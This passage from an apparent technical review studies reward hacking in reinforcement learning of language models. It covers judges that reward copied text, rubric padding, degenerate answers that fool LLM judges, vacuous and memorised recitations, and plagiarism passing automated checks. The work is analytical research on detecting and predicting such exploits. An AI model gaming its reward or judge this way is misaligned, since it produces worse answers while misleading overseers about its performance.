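A judge that rewards overlap for its own sake usually learned to do so from its training data. Pang and colleagues describe three ways learned rewards go wrong. None of their main examples involves copying, so applying their account to copied text is an inference.

Labelling mistakes can teach the judge to reward bad text. A few wrong labels taught the Sudoku judge to accept invalid grids ending in 7. They did so much harm because they all shared a feature that was easy to spot, whereas scattered mistakes would have been much harder to exploit. If hurried labellers regularly choose copied summaries, their mistakes also share a feature, which is the copying itself.

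Correct labels can also mislead a judge if an irrelevant feature accompanies good text. In another Sudoku experiment, every label was right, but 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a digit in the last nine cells that the generator had to fill. The judge scored 99.9% on held-out grids. The generator then learned to avoid repeats in those cells. Early in training, 92.8% of the grids without such a repeat were still invalid, and the judge gave those invalid grids an average reward of 0.98 out of 1.

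The same thing happened with real translations from Chinese into English. Pang and colleagues trained a judge on translations in which professional translators had marked the words that contained errors. The translators had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of errors, which is reasonable, since an ellipsis is rarely a mistranslation. After reinforcement learning against this judge, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. In another run, the policy overused the word "conduct" and produced sentences in which countries "conduct the evidence". BLEU, which measures similarity to a human translation, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a model trained only by imitation.

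This second route best explains why judges reward overlap with the source. Copied sentences in a judge's training data are mostly supported by the source, so overlap predicts the label well. Counting shared words is also easier than working out what a sentence means. A judge can therefore remove much of its training error by learning this shortcut, and ordinary held-out data won't expose it because the shortcut works there too.

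Finally, the judge's training data may contain nothing like the text that the policy learns to write. Pang and colleagues tested this on a task that asks for a summary faithful to every article in a group. The shortest summary in the judge's training data was seven tokens long, but more than 90% of the trained policy's summaries were one or two tokens long. An unfamiliar pattern doesn't always get a high score, but the policy samples many answers, and training reinforces whichever ones the judge scores highly. A reward model whose training data included no answers that only restate the question, such as the earlier reply that the footbridge had closed for "a reason", would be open to the same risk.

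An incomplete criterion is a separate cause from the three routes. Even if the labels are correct, the data broad and the judge accurate, copied sentences will still earn more reward under such a criterion than sentences the model writes itself. The closest example is the tiny summaries described by Pang and colleagues, who point out that an article can technically support a summary that says almost nothing.

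### Rubrics that check only for presence

Rubrics can still be incomplete, even though a developer can list as many criteria as the task needs, because it's much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how lopsided rubrics are and how a policy trained on them behaves.

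In their rubrics, the reward is the weight of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total weight. (The general formula also gives credit for avoiding listed faults.) The team had a language model sort 12,956 criteria, written for 500 medical and science prompts, by what the grader had to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require something to be absent, or require the grader to check independently that a claim is true, carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

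The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on such rubrics. For the medical run, they used a strong grader that agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of criteria. After training, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when it didn't.

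On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model's for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower overall. The policy had learned what the rubric rewarded. The share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence and correctness criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers also became longer and contained more false claims.

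This study measured completeness and padding, not copying, so it provides no direct evidence that rubrics cause a policy to copy. Mahmoud and colleagues also note that their explanation is correlational, since they didn't retrain the policy on reweighted rubrics to see whether the padding went away. They ran each configuration only once.

An answer meets a presence criterion if it contains the required content, regardless of who worded it, so copied text can meet one. The footbridge rubric, for example, has criteria for the cause, the reopening date and a civil tone. An answer that pastes the whole council notice passes on the cause, because the notice mentions the corrosion, but fails on the date, because the notice doesn't give one. The score for pasting therefore depends on how many of the rubric's criteria the source already meets. A developer can check this before training by scoring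 the unedited source as an answer.

Graders also misapply rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit for a criterion and none of the three panel models did. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several requirements and the grader gave credit for meeting only some. In 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. The remaining 29.4% were loose matches, mostly answers that were on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

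A weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, but both made the different types in nearly the same proportions. Loose matching is the weakness that text copied from the prompt would exploit, as in the reply that only restated the resident's question.

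## How reinforcement learning finds the shortcut and amplifies it

Training can reinforce only what the policy writes, so a judge's preference for copied text has no effect on a policy that never copies. Copying spreads when the starting model already copies some of the time and its copies earn more reward than its other answers. For training with a KL penalty, a short formula shows how these two conditions combine.

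### The best policy under a KL penalty

The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty gives each answer a probability of

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × e^(r/β)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is the judge's score for that answer, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The letter ρ, which earlier stood for the share of copied sentences, now stands for the starting model, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The formula multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(r/β). The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must then be rescaled to add up to 1. Ziegler and colleagues used the formula to estimate how much reward was achievable on a test task where they knew the exact reward.

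Suppose the starting model answers by pasting from the documents 10% of the time, and pasted answers score 0.1 more than the rest, roughly the support gap in RAGTruth's human labels. With β at 0.04, GRPO's usual setting, the odds of pasting are multiplied by e^(0.1/0.04), or about 12. They rise from 0.11 to about 1.35, which is a probability of about 57%.

The table shows the same calculation for other starting rates and other rewards for copying. The smallest and largest of these rewards are the average support gaps on ClapNQ and ELI5, respectively.

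| Copied answers at the start | After, with an edge of 0.045 | After, with an edge of 0.10 | After, with an edge of 0.208 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 11% | 65% |
| 10% | 26% | 57% | 95% |
| 40% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

If the starting model never copies, the formula gives zero copying whatever the edge, since zero times any number is zero.

The same arithmetic, run backwards, suggests that a modest preference for copying in the reward was enough to produce the 2019 summarisers. On news, the share of copied sentences rose from 8.3% to 97.5%, which multiplies the odds by about 430. With β at 0.1, that takes a reward edge of 0.6. On Reddit, where β was 0.03, the rise from 3.7% to 71.0% takes an edge of only 0.12. The team had scaled the rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 across the starting model's summaries, so neither edge is large. The calculation is rough because it treats sentences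 as if they were whole summaries and assumes that training reached the optimum. If training stopped short, the real edges were larger.

The worked example also assumes that every pasted answer beats every other answer by exactly 0.1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a version that allows scores to vary, as real ones do. The paper is about flattery of the user's beliefs, but the proof covers any behavior that an answer either shows or doesn't. The behavior becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it have a higher average value of e^(r/β) under the starting model than the answers that don't. When the pressure to raise the reward is weak, this amounts to comparing average rewards, but when it is strong, the few highest-scoring answers largely determine the averages and can reverse the result.

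This matters for a faithfulness reward, which can't exceed 1. As β shrinks towards zero, the formula keeps only the starting model's perfect-scoring answers, in their original proportions. Suppose the starting model pastes 10% of its answers, and that 90% of the pasted answers are perfect, compared with 40% of the others. Pasting then rises to 20% and no further, however small β gets. Copying can grow more on questions where the model's other answers are rarely perfect.

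Copying also competes with every other way to raise the score. When Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with β at 0.04, its copying on ASQA barely changed, while refusals more than doubled. The formula gives how strongly training favors copying over the alternatives included in the calculation, so a forecast that omits one can be badly wrong.

### What GRPO does to the reward edge

GRPO complicates the calculation by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Mroueh (2025) works out the effect in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* for a judge that gives only 1 or 0. If a share p of the answers earns the reward, each of those answers has an advantage of √((1 − p) ÷ p) and each of the others has −√(p ÷ (1 − p)). The advantages are +2 and −0.5 when one answer in five succeeds, and +0.5 and −2 when four in five do.

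The advantages of rewarded and unrewarded answers always differ by at least 2. With β at 0.04, that multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer by at least e^50, so the penalty hardly restrains the optimum. Graded rewards behave similarly. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2, dividing by it turns a 0.1 edge for copying into 0.5. The odds of copying then go up by a factor of more than 200,000, compared with about 12 without the division.

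No real run gets that far. Mroueh's analysis leaves out GRPO's limit on the size of each step and assumes that every round of training finds the best possible policy. Ziegler and colleagues, using PPO, found their policies still significantly short of the optimum after two million samples. In practice, the number of training steps may restrain copying more than the penalty does. Mroueh also proves that the success rate, meaning how often the judge gives a 1, settles above its starting level. The proof applies equally to copied answers that the judge shouldn't have accepted.

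A test with robots suggests that reweighting the starting policy's behavior predicts what training amplifies. *CriticHack* (2026) reweighted the starting policy's attempts at a task by a learned visual reward to predict how training would change its behavior. Across 26 settings, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 for failures in which the robot handled the wrong object.

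In one task, the robot tended to choose which cube to stack by its position, and the learned reward gave higher scores to stacks from one position, whichever cube was there. The reweighting predicted more wrong stacks only when the wrong cube was in the higher-scoring position. In that arrangement, training on the learned reward increased the rate of wrong stacks by 69 percentage points more than training on the true reward did. However, the researchers set the strength of the reweighting to match the reward gain each run reached, which nobody knows before training. The test therefore gives more support for using the method to predict which behaviors will become more common than for using it to predict the size of the increase.

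### Which exploit training finds first

So far the policy has had plenty of copied answers to reinforce. An exploit that it rarely writes has to turn up in the samples first. Lyu and colleagues predict which one training will find from a quantity they call exposure, the number of rewarded samples to expect at each step:

exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate

Exposure is N × propensity × false-positive rate, where N is the number of answers per step, propensity is how often the starting policy writes the pattern, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the policy writes 1% of the time and the judge accepts 80% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.01 × 0.8, or about 2. A pattern that the judge always accepts but that appears only once in 100,000 answers would earn a reward about once every 390 steps, and these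 runs lasted 300 steps.

The study's patterns were 14 kinds of degenerate answer that contain no real attempt at the mathematics problem but that some judges mark as matching the reference answer. The team measured false-positive rates by trying each pattern on each judge with 471 problems. They estimated propensities by drawing 4,000 answers from the starting policy for each set of problems.

The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly ever wrote such answers on its own, with only 19 of 174,760 samples fitting any of the patterns. The team therefore taught it the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with degenerate ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the team rotated these shares across three versions of the policy. This changed the policy's propensity for each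 pattern but not the false-positive rates, so the team could separate the effects of the two.

Exploits can also take hold when nobody plants them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The policy moved sharply away from its starting model, and its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, consistently rewarded these short, superficial answers.

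Lyu and colleagues did 36 main training runs with seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the product of its false-positive rate and its propensity. It had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of these runs, the highest propensity in 2, and neither in 5.

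Further runs tested predictions that the team had recorded before training. Six used policies with only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted that one would win and either the false-positive rate or the propensity predicted the other. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six. In four more runs, a rule rejected one of the patterns outright, as a patch to the judge would. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would win next in three of these, and the false-positive rate in none. Patching the pattern that would have won delayed the first exploit by only 10 or 20 steps, after which another pattern took over.

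Exposure also predicted when the exploit would take hold. In the main runs, doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps this took. The team's fitted curve predicts that a pattern with an exposure of 2 would take hold at about step 138. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in those runs.

A developer who knows only the false-positive rates can still predict fairly well which patterns will be exploited at all. The rates scored 0.937 on this prediction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.974 for exposure. Exposure is most useful for deciding which of several known flaws to fix first.

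It doesn't predict what happens after that. In six runs, a second pattern later took hold, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most responses in a group use the first exploit, the group's average reward rises to match that exploit's reward, so only a pattern the judge accepts more often can still become more common.

### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Exploits developed in 12 of the main runs, all on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight tries. None developed on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their problem set, an exploit developed on the hard problems but not the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some patterns on the easy problems did not become exploits despite exposures as high as 9.4.

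GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, which explains the direction of this result. Early in training, the most exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. If a judge accepts a degenerate answer to a hard problem, that answer may be the only one rewarded in its group of eight. Its advantage is then about 2.6 times what it would typically be on an easy problem, where several honest answers are also rewarded.

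The average effect differs even more, because the judge also rejects some of the degenerate answers. Suppose the judge accepts a pattern 80% of the time. If it accepts 21% of all answers, as on the hard problems, the pattern's average advantage is (0.80 − 0.21) ÷ √(0.21 × 0.79), or about 1.4. If it accepts 64% of all answers, as on the easy problems, the advantage is about 0.3. A pattern accepted 60% of the time would have a negative average advantage on the easy problems, because it would do worse than the average answer. Difficulty may not be the only cause of the difference, because the two sets of problems also came from somewhat different sources.

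Applying these results to copying is an inference, because none of the planted patterns involved copying from a document. The experiments also used a single small policy, only mathematics problems, and no KL penalty. "False-positive rate" doesn't fit copying well either, because a support checker is usually right to accept a pasted sentence. The equivalent measure is how often the judge rewards copying that the developer doesn't want.

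On that reading, copying from supplied documents has high exposure from the start. Pham and colleagues report that before any training, 15.4% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers on ASQA contained no sentence the model had written itself. At that rate, each of their training batches of 32 answers would include about five made entirely of copied sentences, without anyone having to plant them.

The finding about hard prompts applies less well here. Copying grew during training even though Qwen3.5-9B already earned 87.1% of the possible faithfulness reward beforehand, which looks more like Lyu and colleagues' easy problems than their hard ones.

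### Two policies trained on a faithfulness reward

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B with plain GRPO, using the share of supported sentences as the only reward and no KL penalty. Each run made one pass through 3,689 questions, and the model wrote eight answers to each. The table shows the results on ASQA. Exact match is the share of the known short answers that appear in the model's answer. The vacuous share is the percentage of supported authored sentences that the checker also accepts as supported by the question alone.

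| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness reward (%) | 87.1 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 99.8 |
| Copy share (%) | 38.8 | 72.8 | 45.5 | 4.6 |
| Words per answer | 74 | 14 | 24 | 8 |
| Answers with no authored sentence (%) | 15.4 | 81.0 | 47.9 | 5.2 |
| Vacuous share (%) | 21.5 | 18.1 | 25.8 | 58.9 |
| Exact match (%) | 45.5 | 27.6 | 35.2 | 0.5 |

For Qwen, the reward came close to its maximum while the answers got worse. The policy's answers got shorter within the first quarter of training, and its copy share passed 70% by the halfway point. By the end, a typical answer was about one sentence copied directly from the passages, and it was less likely to contain the facts needed to answer the question. If exact match is a fair guide to true quality, this meets even the strict definition of reward hacking.

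Copying alone can't explain the whole gain. Before training, the checker rejected 4.2% of the sentences that Qwen copied on ASQA. A policy that copied every sentence and failed at the same rate would score 95.8%, about three points below what the trained policy reached. Writing less probably made up the difference. An answer with six supported sentences out of eight scores 0.75. Deleting the two unsupported sentences raises the score to 1, and so does deleting everything except one supported sentence.

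In the same run, the share of authored sentences that a separate checker found supported rose from 82.5% to 96.1%. By then, four in five answers contained no authored sentences, so the later figure covers only the few that remained. The increase doesn't show whether the policy became better at writing supported sentences or simply stopped writing the difficult ones.

Llama instead stopped copying almost entirely, though it began with more copying than Qwen. It settled on short, empty statements, most often that a film was made or a song was released. These answered almost nothing but earned 99.8% of the possible reward, so anyone who tracked only the reward and the copy share would have thought the run was a success.

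The starting rates don't predict this, since Llama initially copied more than Qwen and its vacuous share was only slightly higher. Acceptance rates may help explain it. The checker had rejected 5.8% of the sentences that Llama copied, whereas a sentence that follows from the question alone should pass almost every time. A policy that had begun to copy could therefore still gain by switching to vacuous sentences, much as a second exploit overtook the first in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. Pham and colleagues don't report whether Llama went through a copying phase, so this is a guess.

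The formula for the best policy doesn't help here either, because without a KL penalty β is zero, and every policy that always earns the maximum reward is equally good. The one that training reaches depends on which answers it happens to reinforce. Each model was trained only once, so the contrast between Qwen and Llama could reflect a lasting difference between them or chance early in training.

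### Why the advantage can't steer away from copying

Standard GRPO gives every sentence the advantage of the whole answer. Pham and colleagues give an example with two answers of three sentences each. The checker marks all three sentences of the first answer as supported, including a copied one, so the answer scores 1. The second answer has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence, so it scores two thirds. If these two answers make up the group, their advantages are +1 and −1. Training then makes the copied sentence more likely and the two supported sentences in the second answer less likely, because the unsupported sentence lowered that answer's score.

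To measure how often this happens, the team went back to the answers they had sampled from four models before training and worked out whether GRPO would make each sentence more likely, make it less likely or leave it alone. A "grounded" sentence here is one that the model wrote itself, that the passages support and that isn't vacuous.

| Kind of sentence | Pushed up | Pushed down | Unmoved | Pushed up, among those moved |
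|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 36.3% | 14.1% | 49.6% | 72.0% |
| Grounded | 50.1% | 16.3% | 33.6% | 75.5% |
| Vacuous | 40.9% | 28.7% | 30.5% | 58.8% |
| Authored and unsupported | 19.7% | 75.7% | 4.6% | 20.7% |

The signal slightly favors grounded sentences (75.5% in the last column) over copied ones (72.0%), so it is puzzling that training led Qwen to copy more.

A policy can't ensure that every sentence it writes in its own words is grounded. Some turn out unsupported, and GRPO pushes most of those down. Across the three authored rows, weighted by sentence count, GRPO pushes up about 61% of the authored sentences it moves, compared with 72% of the copied ones. It therefore favors copying over writing overall, even though it pushes up grounded authored sentences slightly more often than copied ones. These counts record only the direction of each push, not its size, so they can't show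 how fast copying will grow.

GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages half of the copied sentences, because their answers score exactly the group's average, as happens when all eight answers get full marks. These ties should become more common as the reward nears its maximum. Once nearly every answer is a single pasted sentence that the checker accepts, the rewards in a group no longer differ, and without a KL penalty nothing pushes the policy back towards writing its own sentences.

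## Text copied from memory instead of from the prompt

A policy can also copy text that isn't in its prompt. In the earlier example, a resident asks for an original verse about the footbridge, and the policy writes out a stanza from its pretraining data, the text from which it first learned to predict words. No published training run appears to show a policy learning to do this from a learned judge's rewards. The evidence covers separate parts of the process, and most of it comes from studies of other subjects, such as privacy, mathematics benchmarks and plagiarism in research proposals.

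A text should be much easier to amplify if the policy has memorised it than if it appeared only in the judge's training examples. A policy that memorised a poem in pretraining can already write it, so the judge only has to reward it. If only the judge was trained on the poem, it may score the poem too highly, but the policy would have to produce the words by chance.

### Text that only the reward model has seen

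Pappu and colleagues tested whether developers could train a reward model on private code without the policy later reproducing it. They studied code completion, in which a model fills in missing code. They had Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, write 6,554 short Python programs that used a made-up library, so that no model could know the code from pretraining. They then added these programs to a reward model's training data.

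In 1,489 of the programs, the team replaced a file name with a path that looked like private information, such as "/User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX", and labelled the result good. They used 100 such paths, so each appeared about 15 times. They left the ordinary file names in another 1,503 programs and labelled those bad. For the rest, they picked a random line from each program and labelled it good.

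The reward model trained on the team's planted examples gave high scores to private-looking paths and low scores to ordinary ones, while a reward model trained without these examples scored the two kinds almost alike. A judge can therefore overrate the kind of text that its training data labelled as good.

The team then trained a policy with 1.8 billion parameters against this reward model, using prompts from the same programs. The policy reproduced 0.9% of the planted lines and none of the paths. A model trained directly on the programs by ordinary fine-tuning reproduced 17.6% of the lines and gave the private-looking paths in half of its completions. The result held with larger models and with dialogue instead of code.

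The likely reason is that a reward is a single number for a whole answer. It can make one attempt more likely than another, but it can't provide the text of a file path that the policy has never written.

A weak KL penalty should give the policy more freedom to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. When Pappu and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient to 0.005, the policy ended up answering every prompt with "#", which starts a comment in Python. Comments made up 40–50% of the lines in the planted programs, and every planted line had a "good" label, so the researchers suspect that the reward model had come to associate comments with high scores. They repeated the experiment at the same weak penalty with a reward model trained only on the file-path examples, and again found no reproduced text.

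In another experiment, it was the policy that had memorised the text. The team fine-tuned it on the programs until it had memorised 319 of the planted lines, then trained it against a reward model that had never seen them. With each of the three KL coefficients the team tried, between 43% and 47% of those lines remained memorised. (The paper's abstract says that most memorised examples survive, which slightly overstates these figures.) The coefficient mattered more for the file paths, which the policy initially wrote in 54.8% of completions. That rate stayed the same with a coefficient of 0.5, but fell to 46.8% at 0.1 and 12.6% at 0.005. The reward model didn't particularly favour the paths, so the policy tended to lose them when a lower coefficient let it change more.

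| Had the policy memorised the text? | Had the reward model seen it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0.9% of lines reproduced, and no paths |
| Yes | No | 43–47% of memorised lines survived; paths survived under a strong KL penalty |
| Yes | Yes | Not tested |

A famous poem could easily be both in the policy's pretraining data and among the answers used to train the reward model to recognize good verse. This combination is the worrying one, and no experiment has tested it. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives a rough forecast. If a policy recites a passage 55% of the time, reciting it earns 0.1 extra reward, and β is 0.1, the odds of reciting go up by a factor of about 2.7 and the rate rises to about 77%.

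The protection depends on having a separate reward model. Identity preference optimization trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no judge in between. Two models that Pappu and colleagues trained this way reproduced 18.2% and 19.5% of the planted lines, about as many as direct fine-tuning did. (They were different models from the one in the main experiment, so the comparison is rough.)

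### What reward models remember

A reward model's memory isn't mainly a store of passages. It learns which of two answers won, and Verhoeven and colleagues measured how much of that knowledge depends on having seen the particular comparison. They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each of two collections of human preferences, with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs of answers. Each pair was in the training data of 20 of the models and missing from the other five. The measure is

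memorisation = average probability of choosing the preferred answer, for models trained on the pair − the same average, for models not trained on it

If models that had trained on a pair gave the winning answer an average probability of 0.9, and models that hadn't trained on it gave 0.6, the pair's memorisation score would be 0.3. The score was positive for the vast majority of pairs, so reward models tend to give a winning answer a higher probability if they have trained on it, but few pairs were strongly memorised.

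The reward models did most of their extra learning on comparisons that should have been easy. In PRISM, the smaller collection, people had rated answers from 1 to 100, and a large gap between the two ratings raised accuracy much more on pairs from the training data than on new ones. The reward models also learned incidental features of how researchers had built the collections. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, and the strongest predictor of an answer's score was which model had written it. On unfamiliar pairs, the reward models relied on simple cues, such as length and whether the answer did what the user asked, and chose correctly only 63% of the time on PRISM and 69% on the larger collection.

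The results suggest that a policy could gain by imitating the style of a favoured model, without copying any text. They don't involve recited passages, and the team trained no policy against these judges. The reward models were also small, with one billion parameters, and the team deliberately trained them for longer than was best for accuracy, to bring out memorisation.

A researcher could use the same 25 models to study recited text by having each one score a preferred answer and a paraphrase of it. If the original outscores the paraphrase by more among the models that had trained on the original, the judges are rewarding familiar wording.

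### Recalled answers to benchmark problems

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can bring out text a policy has memorised comes from mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on the correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have had either the skill or the answers.

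Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the Qwen model had memorized the answers. When they gave it only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On newer problems from another benchmark, LiveMathBench, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

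Both teams trace the effect of random rewards to the limit that GRPO, like PPO, places on each update. In Wu and colleagues' example the limit is 20%, so a token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6 before the limit applies. Outside that range, only updates that move the probability back towards 0.5 count. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper bound is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower bound takes effect. Random rewards therefore tend to raise the probability of tokens that the model already favours, which are the tokens of a solution if it has memorised one.

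The teams disagree about what the random rewards amplified. Shao and colleagues point to the habit of reasoning in Python code without running it, which rose from 65% of answers to more than 90%. Wu and colleagues found working Python code in the solutions that Qwen models gave to unfinished problems, and they suspect that the pretraining data included the problems together with worked solutions. The two explanations may overlap, because the models could be reciting some of the "code reasoning" from memory.

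To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that no training data could contain. The Qwen model improved steadily with correct rewards, but only slightly and unstably with random ones. If mathematical skill were enough for random rewards to work, they should have helped here too. The test isn't perfect, because long calculations with many decimal places differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways besides being new.

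Recall probably doesn't account for the whole gain either. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much better without the standard chat formatting, and that most of the apparent gain from training only raised it to that level. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math on problems its authors believe the model had never seen. It concludes that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how widely the policy spreads its choices, an effect that doesn't depend on memorised answers.

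The most direct evidence of recall comes from inside the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed the Qwen model through 150 steps of training on incorrect rewards and tracked perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the answers fell while that of the full text rose. Both rose in Llama and OLMo models, which showed no sign of having memorised the problems. The team also found neurons in the Qwen model that, when turned up or down, raised or lowered its accuracy on the contaminated problems. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the team selected questions by treating any that the model first got wrong and later got right during training as leaked, which assumes part of the conclusion.

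These rewards came from simple programs or from chance, so only some of the lessons apply to learned judges. The update limit works the same way whatever produces the reward, so a policy might recite more under a learned judge even if the judge has no preference for recited text. A developer who sees recitation increase should compare it with a run on random rewards before concluding that the judge caused it. A judge with a reference answer will presumably also give full marks to a recalled answer, because the answer is correct. The developer may then mistake the higher score for better reasoning when the policy may only be remembering more.

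These experiments provide no evidence that a learned judge scores recited text higher than new text. Their rewards were either random or assigned by a program that checks only the final answer, so they did not depend on how the policy worded the rest of its response.

### Why the judge can't see it

A judge can compare text copied from a supplied document with its source, but when a policy recites text from memory, the source isn't in the judge's input. Suppose one policy composes a stanza about a bridge and another recites the same stanza from a book. The judge receives the same prompt and the same words in both cases, so it has to give the same score even though only one policy wrote something original.

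Even a more capable judge can't detect this copying by careful reading alone. It needs the source, either from a search or from its own memory. A judge that has memorised the book still has to recognise the stanza and penalise the response for reciting it. It could easily reward the recitation instead, if familiar-sounding verse tended to win the comparisons it learned from. If a rubric includes "the verse is original", a judge without the source can only guess whether that is true.

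A support checker is less exposed to the problem, because recited text would pass only when it happened to agree with the supplied passages.

Judges can miss copying even when they can search. Gupta and Pruthi (2025, *All That Glitters is Not Novel*) asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 research papers and proposals written by language models. The experts judged that 12 documents (24%) either matched the method of earlier work step by step or borrowed heavily from it without credit, and the earlier work's authors confirmed these cases. The figure was 36% when it included claims that couldn't be confirmed because the earlier work's authors didn't reply.

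Most of the documents came from a system with a built-in plagiarism check. A language model searches an academic database, narrows the results to the ten most similar papers and compares the proposal with each one. The check rejects only about 1% of proposals. All the documents that experts rated as direct copies of a method had passed checks of this kind. Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 real papers, and they concluded that the automated detectors they tried, including a commercial one, weren't good enough.

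People also missed the problem when they weren't looking for it. In an earlier study by other researchers, experts rated machine-written proposals as more novel than human ones. Two of the four proposals that study published as examples turned out to be among the plagiarised documents.

This evidence is only indirectly about reciting. The documents reused ideas, usually in new words, and no reinforcement learning was involved. The system also retrieves papers before it writes, so some of the borrowed methods may have come from the prompt rather than from memory. The experts looked only at machine-written documents, so the study can't show how often the same search would find borrowing in human proposals. Still, the study shows that a judge can approve copied work even when it is specifically checking for copying, which an ordinary reward model doesn't do.

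### The missing case in creative writing

*Writing-Zero* (2025) describes two exploits in creative writing, answers that grow too long and answers that end with text praising or justifying the answer. A policy trained against an ordinary reward model added explanations about seven times as long as those from a policy trained with the paper's own method. The exploits reported in creative writing don't include recitation, although a judge would be most likely to reward it there, since good verse is hard to write and pretraining data contain plenty of it.

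The lack of a reported case is weak evidence that this never happens, because a recited stanza is harder to detect than self-praise, which anyone can notice. Finding the stanza requires searching the training data.

Measurements in *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the usual training after pretraining makes models recite less. The researchers had models write stories, poems and speeches, then counted how many of their 11-word sequences also appeared in a large collection of training text. For Llama3.1-8B, the share was 17.3% after pretraining, 15.0% after fine-tuning on example answers, and 8.7% after further training with preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The researchers didn't separate the effects of those last two stages, so the drop can't be credited to a learned judge, and a different judge could still increase recitation. Still, if training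 on preferences generally rewarded recitation, the share should have risen.

### Rewarding text for being different

If the developer knows what text a model has memorised, the reward can directly penalise the model for reproducing it. *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* (Kassem, 2023) was an early attempt to do this, aimed at protecting privacy. Kassem took 15,000 extracts from the pretraining data of the GPT-Neo models, gave a model 50 tokens of each, and had it write the next 50. The basic reward was 100 minus a score for how many words and phrases the output shared with the true continuation. Kassem trained the model using PPO with a KL penalty.

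The models learned to write something different, but Kassem observed that a policy could also score well by producing blank space or repeating the same words, since neither resembles the original. In the paper's example of success, a model given a person's name changes the memorised address "187 bob street" to "12 red street". This protects the person's privacy by making the answer false, which would be a bad approach for a system that is supposed to be accurate.

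Chen and colleagues used paraphrases to avoid this. They tested a model on a million web documents, giving it 64 tokens of each, and kept the 16,000 passages whose next 32 tokens it reproduced most closely. A larger model reworded each passage, and the team trained the original model to prefer the new wording. They used direct preference optimization, which needs no judge and no sampling from the model being trained, so that model had no score to exploit during training.

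The share of book extracts that Llama3.1-8B continued with more than half of the original's words in the same order fell from 15.6% to 1.6%, and overlap in creative writing fell from 17.3% to 12.9%. But the model also lost most of its ability to quote on request. Its success rate at giving the opening of a named book or poem fell from 26.5% to 1.5%.

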